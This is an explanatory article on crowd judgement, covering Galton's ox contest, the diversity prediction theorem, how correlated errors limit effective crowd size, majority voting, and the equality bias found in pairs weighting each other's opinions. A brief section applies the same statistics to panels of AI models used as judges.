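# Equality bias and social influence in crowd judgement

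## What makes the average of many estimates accurate?

When many people separately guess a quantity, such as an animal's weight or next year's unemployment rate, their combined estimate tends to be closer to the true value than most of the individual guesses. This is called the wisdom of crowds. James Surowiecki's 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds* made the phrase popular, but statisticians had been discussing the effect for about a century. It depends on people's errors pointing in different directions, so that they offset one another in the average. Two habits weaken the effect. People who see each other's estimates tend to move towards them, which psychologists call social influence, and this can turn separate errors into a shared one. People also tend to give better and worse judges nearly equal weight, whatever the real gap between them, which is called equality bias.

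### The ox at Plymouth

Francis Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907), published in *Nature*, describes a competition at a Plymouth livestock show to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Competitors paid sixpence to enter, and the best guesses won prizes. Of about 800 cards, Galton discarded thirteen as defective or illegible and ranked the other 787 guesses by size. The median, or middle guess, was 1,207 lb, which was 9 lb (0.8 per cent) above the actual weight of 1,198 lb. Individual guesses were generally much less accurate. Half were below 1,162 lb or above 1,236 lb, and one in twenty was about 1,074 lb or less. Galton thought it helped that the fee kept out jokers, the prizes gave everyone a reason to try, and no speeches had influenced the guesses.

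Two of those figures are wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets in London and found that the median was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. Galton had miscopied the ox's weight and then seems to have altered the wrong number when trying to correct it. The median was therefore 11 lb too high, still an error of under one per cent. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton reported only later, was 1,197 lb, exactly the weight of the ox. One competitor also guessed exactly 1,197 lb, so the mean only tied with the winner. Wallis's figures rule out the popular claim, repeated in Bang and Frith's (2017) review *Making better decisions in groups*, that the average beat the winning entry.

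The crowd may also have been unusually expert. F. H. Perry-Coste wrote to *Nature* from Cornwall to object that most entrants in such contests were butchers and farmers, who judge cattle for a living, so the result reflected expert judgement. Galton (1907) replied that 800 was too many for most of them to be experts and that the guesses at both ends were too wild, but admitted he had no facts to test this. The objection has some force, because averaging can only bring out knowledge that is already in the crowd, however thinly spread.

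### Bias and scatter

Each person's error is the sum of the bias, which is how far the crowd's average is from the true value, and the scatter, which is how far that person's estimate is from the crowd's average. Averaging cancels the scatter, because departures from an average always add up to zero, but it doesn't remove the bias. For example, if the true value is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 110, their average is 90. Their departures from it are −20, 0 and +20, which cancel, but the average is still 10 too low.

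With only three people, some of that 10 may be bad luck in who happened to answer. If people's scatter is independent, the part of the average's squared error that comes from chance is inversely proportional to the number of people, so it is a hundredth as large for a hundred people as for one. But if the population they come from leans 10 too low, even a million of them will give an average very close to 90.

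The social scientist Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, put the same split into an equation and named it the diversity prediction theorem:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the crowd's average and the true value. Average individual error is the mean of the squared distances between each person's estimate and the true value. Diversity is the mean of the squared distances between each person's estimate and the crowd's average. For the three guesses:

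| Estimate | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the average (90) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 100 | 400 |
| Mean | 366.7 | 266.7 |

The difference, 366.7 − 266.7, is 100, and the average did indeed miss by 10, which squares to 100.

If t is the true value, c the crowd's average and x one person's estimate, that person's error x − t equals (x − c) + (c − t). Squaring gives (x − c)² + (c − t)² plus a cross term, 2(x − c)(c − t). The cross term averages to zero across the crowd because the departures x − c sum to zero. The average individual squared error therefore equals diversity, which is the average of (x − c)², plus the collective squared error, (c − t)².

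Diversity is a mean of squares, so it can't be negative, and the crowd's squared error therefore never exceeds the average squared error of its members. The crowd can also beat its best member. In Page's example, seven forecasters predicted the order in which teams would pick the top twelve players in the 2005 American football draft. Their squared errors ran from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3, and their diversity was 102.9, so the crowd's squared error was 34.4, lower than that of any of the seven. Page adds that this won't always happen.

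### What the theorem leaves open

Page also writes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability, and calls this a mathematical fact. The two terms do count equally in the equation, but the claim is misleading as advice on how to put a crowd together, because nobody can change one term and hold the other fixed. If the person who guessed 70 had guessed 10, diversity would rise sevenfold, to 1,866.7, but average individual error would rise by more, to 2,766.7, and the collective error would go from 100 to 900. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection at length, and notes that Page concedes the point in a later book, which says that picking the most diverse team makes even less sense than picking the most accurate one. The safe reading is that, of two crowds with the same average individual error, the more diverse one has the more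 accurate mean, as explained in *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi.

Suppose social influence moves each of the three people halfway towards the group's average, so that they now guess 80, 90 and 100. Diversity falls from 266.7 to 66.7, and average individual error falls by the same amount, from 366.7 to 166.7, so the collective error stays at 100. A loss of diversity therefore does not by itself make the average less accurate, but the three people now agree more closely without being any nearer the truth as a group. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found roughly this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, when they let Zurich students see one another's estimates.

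The advantage of averaging also depends on the choice to square the errors. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 75 and 99, their average, 87, misses by 13. Its squared error is 169, while the guessers' squared errors average 313. On plain distance the average only ties, since the guessers miss by 25 and 1, which is 13 on average. On the square root of the distance, it does worse than the guessers do on average. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a case of this last kind to argue that the theorem is a tautology about squares and offers no evidence that people gain by compromising. That seems right. On plain distance, averaging helps only when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth. When everyone errs in the same direction, whether the average beats the typical guesser depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes large misses.

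### How often the crowd does well

The ox is a single contest, and people remember it because the crowd's estimate was so accurate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) covers 15,455 contests. They come from a long-running survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, in which an average of about 35 economists forecast figures such as unemployment and output for the current quarter and the next four. The crowd's mean forecast was off by 20 per cent on average, compared with about 22 per cent for a forecaster picked at random and 15 per cent for the winner of each contest. The mean beat every participant in 1.5 per cent of the contests.

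Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that the crowd's reputation comes mostly from selective attention, and they are probably right about the reputation. Still, nobody knows the winner of a contest beforehand, and the crowd did much better than a standard statistical forecasting model, which missed by 31 per cent.

The narrow gap between 20 and 22 is more informative. The economists do not see each other's forecasts before sending in their own, yet averaging removed only about a tenth of the error. The most likely explanation is that most of their error is bias, because they work from much the same published figures and the same shocks surprise them all. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari argue against the idea that errors cancel because they found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.03) between how lopsided a set of forecasts was and how badly it did. That is weaker evidence than they think,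 because a perfectly symmetrical set of forecasts can still be far from the truth.

### Which average

The arithmetic mean, median and geometric mean differ when estimates are skewed, meaning that they trail off much further on one side than on the other. An extreme guess shifts the arithmetic mean in proportion to how far out it is, but the median is unaffected by how far out the extremes lie. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back, so a guess ten times too high and a guess ten times too low cancel. Guesses at unfamiliar quantities tend to skew upwards, because people get the order of magnitude wrong and nobody can guess below zero. Lorenz and colleagues asked people for the number of assaults registered in Switzerland in 2006, which was 9,272. The median of the first guesses was 4,000, the geometric mean 6,039 and the arithmetic mean 135,051.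 Across their six questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's own first guess in only 21.3 per cent of cases. When the comparison used logarithms, the crowd's average was closer in 77.1 per cent.

A researcher who chooses which kind of average to use after seeing the answers can therefore make a crowd look wise or foolish. Lorenz and colleagues had a principled reason to use the geometric mean, because their estimates were roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the estimates followed a bell curve. Even so, the geometric mean was too low on all six questions, by between 12 and 55 per cent. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) shows that the arithmetic mean of log-normal estimates is higher than the median by a factor that grows with their spread. If the typical guess is too low, the arithmetic mean may land near the truth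 or far above it, and nobody can tell which without knowing the bias. In Plymouth the estimates were skewed the other way. The low guesses were further out than the high ones and pulled the mean 11 lb below the median, where it happened to match the weight of the ox.

Galton preferred the median to the mean on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would reject any other value as too high or too low. He objected that the mean gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness, a phrase Karl Pearson recorded in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of his Galton biography. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) add the more technical reason that averaging has a clear meaning only where the scale is not arbitrary. Experts' ratings of an earthquake's severity, for example, have different means on linear and logarithmic scales, while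 the median requires only that the ratings can be ordered from low to high.

### Independence and weighting

Estimates are independent when knowing one person's error gives no clue to anyone else's. Organisers try to approach this by collecting every answer before anyone sees another. Bang and Frith point out that this prevents only one of the two ways in which groups lose independence, which is members adapting to each other. Members may also have had similar experiences and read the same sources, in which case they will make similar mistakes even when kept apart. The Philadelphia forecasters seem to be an example. When errors are correlated, each extra person improves the average less, and a short formula gives the point at which more people stop being worth asking.

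A person's weight is how much their estimate counts towards the group's answer. The arithmetic mean gives everyone the same weight. If some members are more reliable than others and the group knows which, it can do better by giving the more reliable members more weight. In experiments on equality bias, pairs of people tended not to do this enough.

Independence and good weighting are separate, and a group can have either one without the other. Suppose ten engineers send in sealed estimates of what a bridge will cost, and the chair gives a new recruit's figure as much weight as that of someone who has built six bridges. The estimates may be independent, but the weighting is poor. Now suppose the ten first talk for an hour and settle around a figure that one of them has misremembered, and the chair then weights their final estimates perfectly by track record. The weighting makes almost no difference,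 because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, which are now close together. If all ten estimates are below the real cost, any weighted average of them will be too.

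## How much do correlated errors cost a large crowd?

Adding members can shrink the chance part of a crowd's error toward zero if their errors are independent, but only down to a minimum above zero if the errors are correlated. Correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the errors are unrelated, and at 1 they rise and fall exactly together, so a second opinion adds nothing. Among forecasters the correlation is usually well above 0, and even a modest correlation means a large crowd reduces chance error only as much as a handful of independent people would.

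### The formula

Suppose that n people judge many questions and are all equally good. Nobody leans high or low in the long run, each person's average squared error is s², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The crowd's error on a question is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n, so its average square is the average square of that sum divided by n². Multiplying out the squared sum gives n products of a person's error with itself, which average s² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, which average r × s² each. Adding these up and dividing by n² gives:

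average squared error of the crowd = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As the crowd grows, the term (1 − r)/n goes to zero but r doesn't change. When r is positive, each person's error can be treated as the sum of a part the whole crowd shares and a part unique to that person, with the shared part making up a fraction r of s². On any one question, the shared part is the crowd's bias. A panel's errors can therefore be strongly correlated even if its estimates are too high on some questions, too low on others, and unbiased on average across all questions.

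A crowd of m independent judges would have an average squared error of s²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective crowd size:

effective crowd size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When judges' errors have a positive correlation r, a crowd of any size counts as at most 1/r independent judges. When r is 0.2, ten judges count as 3.6 independent ones, 100 count as 4.8, and no crowd counts as more than 5.

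| Correlation r | 2 people | 10 people | 100 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If some pairs are more alike than others, the average correlation over all pairs takes the place of r.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources would be as informative as a set of dependent ones, and described the upper limits on that number as "remarkably low". Hogarth had published a closely related formula in 1978 for the correlation between a group's mean estimate and the truth, based on the number of experts and how strongly each expert's estimates correlate with the truth and with the other experts' estimates. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts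 Correlated?*, point out that the two formulas are essentially equivalent.

Hogarth concluded that adding an expert who differs from the others can improve a panel more than adding a more accurate one who doesn't. Suppose a forecaster's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10. Averaging with an equally good colleague whose errors correlate with the first forecaster's at 0.8 lowers this to only 9.5. Averaging with a worse forecaster, whose typical error is 14 but whose errors are independent, lowers it to 8.6. But if the newcomer's errors are independent and their typical error is above about 17, the average is worse than the first forecaster alone.

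### How strongly forecasters' errors correlate

*Aggregating Subjective Forecasts* (Ashton and Ashton, 1985) used forecasts by thirteen executives, managers and sales staff at Time Inc. of how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year. Each person made 42 forecasts, one at each of three points in fourteen past years. For each forecast, everyone worked from the same five figures without knowing which year they came from. Ashton and Ashton then averaged the forecasts of every possible group, from two people to all thirteen, and recorded the average percentage error for each group size.

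The error fell from 10.52 per cent for one person to 7.19 per cent for thirteen. A second person produced about half of that gain, and five people achieved 85 per cent of it. The formula reproduces the whole curve almost exactly with r set at 0.42, if the average miss shrinks in proportion to the square root of the average squared error.

| Forecasters averaged | Measured error (%) | Formula with r = 0.42 (%) |
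|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.52 | 10.52 |
| 2 | 8.89 | 8.86 |
| 3 | 8.23 | 8.24 |
| 5 | 7.69 | 7.70 |
| 8 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 13 | 7.19 | 7.17 |

By this calculation, the thirteen staff are equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number of similar staff would miss by about 6.8 per cent.

Broomell and Budescu report a higher average correlation for the same thirteen people, 0.60, but it is between their forecasts, not their errors. Forecasts correlate partly because they all follow the truth. Two people guessing the heights of a child, a door and a tower will give highly correlated answers even if their errors are unrelated. The same caution applies to the correlations that Broomell and Budescu collect from earlier research, which are 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They infer that consulting many experts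 often isn't worthwhile. If these were all correlations between errors, a panel of doctors of any size would be worth at most 1.3 independent doctors, but Broomell and Budescu describe them only as correlations between experts.

The high correlation figures are probably about right for economists, even for errors. In the Philadelphia survey, averaging about 35 forecasters cut the typical error only from 22 to 20 per cent. The same calculation as for *Time* gives a correlation of roughly 0.8, so the 35 economists count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

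Other experts' errors appear to be less correlated. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined data from structured expert judgement, in which specialists give a median estimate and a range for each quantity, and researchers later compare these with the true value. The accuracy of one expert's median was only modestly related to the accuracy of another's. There was a much weaker relationship between experts in whether their 90 per cent ranges contained the true value. Agreement among experts also did not predict how well their panel performed, which is what one would expect if some panels agree because they share a mistake.

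Cooke's data also show a weakness in the formula, which assumes that an average squared error exists and settles down as data accumulate. The experts' percentage errors had very fat tails, meaning huge misses were common enough to keep shifting the average. Larger panels did worse on average percentage error, although their stated ranges became more accurate. With such errors, each new member adds another chance of a wild estimate, which can pull the mean far off.

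### Why people who never talk make the same mistakes

Broomell and Budescu modelled why judges who work separately give similar answers. In their model, each judge weights a set of cues, such as medical test results or past share prices, and adds them up with some random error. Two judges' estimates are more alike when they weight the cues similarly, when there are more cues, and above all when the cues are correlated with each other.

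Suppose one doctor predicts heart disease from blood pressure alone and another from body weight alone. Heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so the two will often worry about the same patients even though they use no information in common. In the model, if neither doctor makes slips, their predictions correlate exactly as strongly as blood pressure and weight do. Choosing advisers who rely on different evidence therefore helps less than it seems to when the pieces of evidence are related.

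Random slips make judges less alike, and averaging can remove them because they are independent. More of them would still be undesirable, because they make each judge less accurate. As with diversity, a low correlation between judges' errors is useful only if the individual errors are not much larger as a result.

### The shared-information problem

Shared evidence can mislead a crowd even if every member uses it perfectly. Palley and Soll (2019) studied this in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, with experiments that included biased coins. Everyone saw the same set of flips, and some or all participants also saw extra flips.

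Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A hundred people watch the same ten flips, and four are heads. Each person then watches ten more flips alone. Each person's sensible estimate of the coin's chance of heads is the share of heads in all twenty flips they have seen. The shared flips were 40 per cent heads and the private flips average about 60 per cent across the crowd, so the estimates average about 50 per cent.

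Between them, these people have seen 1,010 flips, about 604 of them heads, so pooling the flips would give an estimate of 59.8 per cent. Their average is 10 points too low because it counts the ten public flips a hundred times. Nobody in the crowd has made a mistake, and adding a thousand more people would not move the average from 50, since they would all have seen the same ten public flips.

In this setting, the correlation of errors, r, is the share of each person's evidence that everyone else also has. Half of each person's evidence is public, so half of the average squared error is shared, r is 0.5 and the effective crowd size can't exceed 2. If each person saw ten public flips and forty private ones, r would be 0.2 and the effective crowd size couldn't exceed 5.

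In Palley and Soll's remedy, called pivoting, each person also guesses the average of everyone else's estimates. In the example, someone whose own estimate is 50 expects other people's private flips to come out at 50 per cent heads, and so expects their estimates to average 45, halfway between 40 and 50. Across the crowd these guesses average 45, while the estimates themselves average 50. The gap suggests that private evidence is pulling the estimates up from what everybody saw. The simplest version adds the gap to the average estimate once, giving 55. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes adding it twice, which gives 60 and is exactly right here because private evidence makes up half of what each person knows. With less private evidence, the ideal correction would be larger. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd, doubling the gap is the largest correction of this type that never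 has a higher expected squared error than the plain mean, whatever the mix of public and private evidence.

Rilling tested the doubled correction on twelve existing datasets, covering calorie counts, grocery prices, coin flips, basketball results and general knowledge, and it was more accurate than the simple mean on all of them. Where every participant had private coin flips, the typical error fell from 7.5 to 5.3 percentage points. On the basketball games in the round of 64 teams, the error fell only from 0.434 to 0.431, on a probability scale from 0 to 1. In half of the datasets, the correction that would have worked best was more than five times the gap. If people had answered as the model assumes, private evidence would have had less than a fifth of the weight in those crowds' averages. That fraction is rough because people do not reason about each other so precisely, but it fits the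 high correlations among economists.

### Yes-or-no votes

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote if voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their votes are independent. As the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches zero. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies it to fourteen independent AI models that are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. If the models split eight to six, though, the chance that the eight are right is only 84.5 per cent.

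Positive dependence between votes usually lowers these figures, but the pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine by how much. Two very large crowds can lose different amounts of accuracy even if, in both, each voter is right 70 per cent of the time and any two voters' errors have a correlation of 0.2.

- In the first crowd, everybody repeats the same newspaper on a fifth of the questions, and the newspaper is right 70 per cent of the time. On all other questions people vote independently. The majority is right on every independent question and on 70 per cent of the newspaper's, which comes to 94 per cent.
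- In the second crowd nobody copies anyone, but on three questions in ten the evidence that everybody has points the wrong way. On those questions each voter is right only 38.7 per cent of the time, against 83.4 per cent on the rest. The majority is wrong on all three and right on the other seven, so it does no better than a single voter.

The second crowd would do better if it were smaller, because a small group sometimes gets a misleading question right by luck and a huge one almost never does. A majority vote of eleven of its members would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

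*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that crowds with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy. It also describes Krishna Ladha's 1992 extension of the theorem, which gives conditions on the voters' average competence and overall dependence under which a majority still beats the average voter. Ladha also showed that negative dependence between groups can help even when some voters know little. For instance, two camps that read rival newspapers may make mistakes on different questions and so correct each other.

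Dietrich and List prove a more realistic version of the theorem by treating everything that affects all the voters, such as shared evidence or earlier discussion, as part of the situation. Votes are independent within a given situation, but the voters' chance of being right varies between situations. Larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones if each chance below one half is no more common than the chance equally far above it (40 per cent no more common than 60 per cent, for example). Even then, their accuracy generally levels off below 100 per cent, because some situations mislead nearly everyone.

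The second crowd above fails the condition because it faces questions that people get right 38.7 per cent of the time but none that they get right 61.3 per cent of the time. It is hard to know whether a real electorate or committee meets the condition, because nobody can tell beforehand which questions are misleading. Using a different model of correlated votes, Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate after that. When a crowd averages numbers, adding an equally good judge who is no more correlated with the others than they are with each other never increases the average squared error, but majority voting has no such guarantee.

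### Panels of AI models

AI developers sometimes use several language models as a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on 1,000 items with known correct labels. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. By the effective crowd size formula, the nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, almost the same as the figure for the thirteen *Time* forecasters. Adding more similar models, however many, would not raise the panel's effective size above 2.6.

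All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these shared errors came from the models choosing the label "contradiction" too readily, a bias that voting cannot correct because all nine share it. That label was correct for only 16.5 per cent of the items.

Asking one model many times is less effective than asking several models. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, had three models estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. For the two weight tasks, they asked each model 75 times per picture, at five settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The median of one answer from each model, taken at the setting with the least variation, worked best overall. The extra answers raised the cost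 without a significant gain in accuracy. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the median was closer than any single model. Repeated answers from one model vary around that model's own bias, so collecting more of them does not remove the bias. The three models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the size of the benefit may differ for current ones.

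## Do people weight each other's opinions by competence?

People do weight each other's opinions by competence, but much less than their differences in competence justify. The main evidence is four experiments that Mahmoodi and colleagues published in 2015 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Pairs of volunteers had to settle disagreements about something they had both just seen. The better member of a pair tended to give the worse one's opinion too much weight, and the worse member tended to give the better one's too little. Mahmoodi and colleagues named this pattern equality bias.

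### The task

The two members of each pair sat with a screen between them and watched two brief displays, one after the other. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*, each display had six nearly identical circles, and one circle in one of the displays was slightly darker than the rest. Each person separately said which display had the odd circle and how confident they were. When their answers differed, the researchers picked one of them at random as arbitrator to decide for both. Each pair completed 256 trials.

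Spotting a dark circle is very different from hiring someone or pricing a bridge, but it suits the question because every trial has a right answer. The researchers could therefore measure people's competence from their own answers instead of relying on job titles or reputation. Each trial has only two possible answers, so when members disagree, exactly one is right, and the arbitrator only has to decide whom to believe. The arbitrator was chosen at random, so better and worse members held the role about equally often, and the researchers could compare how they behaved.

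### How often people followed their partner

Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), which reproduces University College London's press release on the study, reports that 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China took part. It also gives the main results as plain percentages:

| Who decided for the pair | How often the partner was right | How often the arbitrator followed the partner |
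|---|---|---|
| The better member | about 30% | more than 40% |
| The worse member | about 70% | about 50% |

The release presents 70 and 30 per cent as the members' general success rates, but they only make sense as success rates in disagreements, because someone who was right on 30 per cent of all trials would do worse than chance. The gap in accuracy across all trials was probably smaller. For example, if the better member is right on 80 per cent of trials and the worse on 63 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 42 per cent of trials, or 108 out of 256, and the better member will be right in 70 per cent of those.

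The release also calls it logical for the better member to follow the worse one 30 per cent of the time. That would be ideal only for an arbitrator who could tell exactly which disagreements the worse partner had got right. An arbitrator who knew only the two track records should never follow the worse partner, because always siding with the better one is right 70 per cent of the time and any random mixture is right less often. Real arbitrators fall in between because they also have confidence ratings, and a worse judge who is certain may be more likely to be right than a better judge who is guessing. The best rate was therefore probably below 30 per cent for the better member and above 70 per cent for the worse one, which puts both further from the ideal than the release suggests.

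They did not treat each other as exactly equal, though. The better member's answer prevailed in a little under 60 per cent of disagreements when the better member arbitrated and in about 50 per cent when the worse one did. The average, roughly 55 per cent, is much nearer to an even split than to 70 per cent.

The two rates in the table also show a slight preference for one's own answer. If both members had applied the same rule, such as always choosing the more confident answer, it would not have mattered which of them arbitrated. The better member followed the worse one in just over 40 per cent of disagreements, so under the same rule the worse member would have followed the better one in nearly 60 per cent. The actual figure was about 50. Equality bias and this preference both lead the worse member to give the better one's opinion too little weight, while for the better member the two biases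 partly cancel.

### Separating competence from confidence

Counting how often people follow a partner does not show how much they allow for the partner's competence, because confidence also affects the choice. Better judges may be confident more often, or at least more confident when they are right. Someone who ignored track records and always chose the more confident answer could therefore side with the better judge more than half the time. Mahmoodi and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mathematical model to the arbitrators' choices.

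The model starts with a running record of how often each member has been right so far. It then scales each record by the confidence that the member has just stated, so that a good judge's hesitant answer can count for less than a mediocre judge's firm one. Finally, it multiplies the partner's side by a number called gamma (γ), which the researchers estimate from the arbitrator's choices. In simplified form, the arbitrator follows the partner when:

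γ × partner's success rate × partner's confidence > own success rate × own confidence

Suppose the arbitrator is right 80 per cent of the time and gives a confidence of 2, while the partner is right 63 per cent of the time and gives a confidence of 3. The arbitrator's weighted confidence is 0.80 × 2 = 1.60, and the partner's is 0.63 × 3 = 1.89. With γ at 1, the arbitrator follows the partner. With γ at 0.8, the partner's weighted confidence falls to 1.51, and the arbitrator keeps their own answer.

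A single choice like this shows only whether γ is above or below some threshold. Over a whole session, one person might arbitrate about fifty disagreements with different combinations of confidence ratings, and the best estimate of γ is the value that reproduces the most of those choices. The researchers then compared this estimate with the optimal γ, the value that would have served the pair best given the same answers and confidence ratings.

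The optimal γ generally differs between the two members. In the example, the better member's success rate is only 1.27 times the worse member's (80 against 63), but when they disagree, the better member is right 2.33 times as often (70 against 30). Multiplying by raw success rates therefore understates the gap. In this simplified version, the better member should usually correct for this with a γ below 1 and the worse member with a γ above 1. Mahmoodi and colleagues found that the better members gave their partner more weight than was optimal and the worse members gave their partner less.

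Comparing against an optimum matters because confidence ratings are unreliable. In the doctoral thesis *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, Mahmoodi's co-author Bang (2015) found that members of a pair match each other's average confidence whether or not they are equally likely to be correct. If a better judge lowers their ratings to the partner's level, the ratings no longer show who is better, and the arbitrator has to rely more on the track record. The optimum accounts for this because the researchers calculate it from the ratings people actually gave.

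Bang writes that people can allow for differences in competence "to some extent" but not adequately. Bang also writes in the same summary that people weight a partner's beliefs as if both were equally good, regardless of the true difference. The first description fits the figures better. "Equal say" is a fair approximation, but the split was not literally 50–50, because people in the experiments did adjust for competence, though too little.

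### Visible scores, a wider gap and payment

An arbitrator might give a worse partner too much weight because the arbitrator loses track of who has been right, cannot notice a small gap in competence, or does not care enough about the answer. Mahmoodi and colleagues ran three further experiments with changed procedures, each addressing one of these possibilities.

In the visible-score experiment, the researchers showed both members how well each of them was doing throughout the session, so nobody had to remember, but the bias persisted. Bahador Bahrami, the senior author, said in the university's press release that people shown exactly how competent they were "still gave each other more or less equal say". Arbitrators could see from the scores whose opinion deserved more weight, even if they couldn't tell how much more. It isn't obvious, for example, that scores of 80 against 63 call for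 weights of 70 against 30.

The equality bias persisted when the researchers widened the gap in competence by secretly making the task harder for the less competent member of each pair. This suggests that people did not ignore competence merely because their partners were nearly as good as they were.

In the payment experiment, participants earned money for correct decisions. Equal weighting therefore cost them money, so indifference is a poor explanation for it. The sums may still have been too small to outweigh the awkwardness of repeatedly overruling someone, which is one of several social explanations that researchers have suggested.

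The bias persisted in all three variations, but they might still have reduced it. A visible score, for example, might have cut it by a third. Checking this would require comparing the size of the bias between experiments, which used different people in different places. The corresponding chapter of Bang's thesis lists Denmark, Iran and China for the first experiment, Iran alone for the second, Denmark and Iran for the third and the United Kingdom for the fourth. The 98 men in the press release were probably the 49 pairs of the baseline experiment, since they came from Denmark, Iran and China. Any difference between the British volunteers and the baseline pairs could come from the payment or from the country. Medical Xpress reports no significant differences between the three baseline countries, which makes an effect of country somewhat less likely but doesn't establish how similar the three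 were.

### Could luck explain it?

Researchers identify the better member of a pair from the results, and some of the gap between the two scores is luck. Two equally good judges will rarely get exactly the same score, and the one who scores higher will look more competent. An arbitrator who gave that partner equal weight would be behaving sensibly, but would look biased compared with an optimum calculated afterwards from the scores. The underlying effect is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. Bang's thesis has a section on whether it could account for equality bias.

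A rough calculation suggests that luck explains only about 4 of the 20 percentage points by which the better members exceeded 50 per cent. If a pair disagrees 108 times and the two members are equally good, the one who comes out ahead will on average have been right in about 54 per cent of the disagreements. Luck is also less of a concern in the widened-gap experiment, because the researchers created part of the difference and knew which member they had handicapped.

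Arbitrators can also be defended early in a session, when they have not had time to find out who is better, but they do not need long. When one member is right in 70 per cent of disagreements, that member will be ahead after twenty of them about 95 per cent of the time. In the example above, a pair would reach twenty disagreements after roughly 50 of its 256 trials. An arbitrator who kept count could then rely on the better judge for most of the session.

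### Estimates on a number line

Bang's thesis lists four recurring criticisms of this line of research, about how well the partners know each other, the feedback they get, the type of task and the scale on which they state their confidence. *Who Gains More* (Sella, Blakey and colleagues, 2018) addresses several of these with an experiment on placing numbers. It put sixty university students of mathematics and the humanities into thirty pairs of strangers. Each student saw a line running from −1,000 to 1,000, with no marks in between, and moved a slider to where a given number belonged. Students worked alone in all three rounds of 48 numbers, but in the second they knew they would share their answers.

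After each of the shared estimates, both students saw the two positions on the same line. They talked and took turns moving a joint slider until neither wanted to change it. They could settle anywhere on the line, and did not have to choose between their two answers or rate their confidence numerically. The researchers called the more accurate member of each pair the expert and the other the novice, based on their individual estimates before they shared them.

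Sella and colleagues measured weight by placing each joint estimate on a scale from 0, the novice's position, to 1, the expert's. In their example, the right position is 100, the novice chooses 50, the expert chooses 120, and they agree on 80. The joint estimate is 30 of the 70 units from the novice to the expert, so the expert's weight is 0.43. A weight of 0.71 would have given the right position.

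In 98 per cent of trials, the joint estimate lay between the two private ones, most often halfway between them or exactly on one of them. Sella and colleagues concluded that the pairs were averaging and that this showed a strong equality bias. The clustering around the halfway point is better evidence for this than the 98 per cent figure, which would also fit any other compromise, including one that gave the expert nine-tenths of the weight.

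Sella and colleagues also compared how far each member moved the joint slider. The expert and the novice each moved it further in 43 per cent of trials, and they moved it equally far in the other 14 per cent. This is weaker evidence of equal influence than it seems, because the two took turns to go first and whoever went first probably had most of the distance to cover. The result could therefore come out even regardless of whose opinion prevailed.

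In the opening round, which played no part in deciding who counted as an expert, the experts typically missed by about 45 units and the novices by about 65. If their errors were independent and unbiased, the most accurate weighted average would weight each person in inverse proportion to their squared error, giving the expert about two-thirds of the weight. The errors were probably not independent, because the right position lay outside the interval between the two estimates in 60 per cent of trials, and independent errors would put it there only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, that implies a correlation of about 0.3, which raises the expert's ideal share to about three-quarters. Both shares are well above the half that an expert gets when people split the difference.

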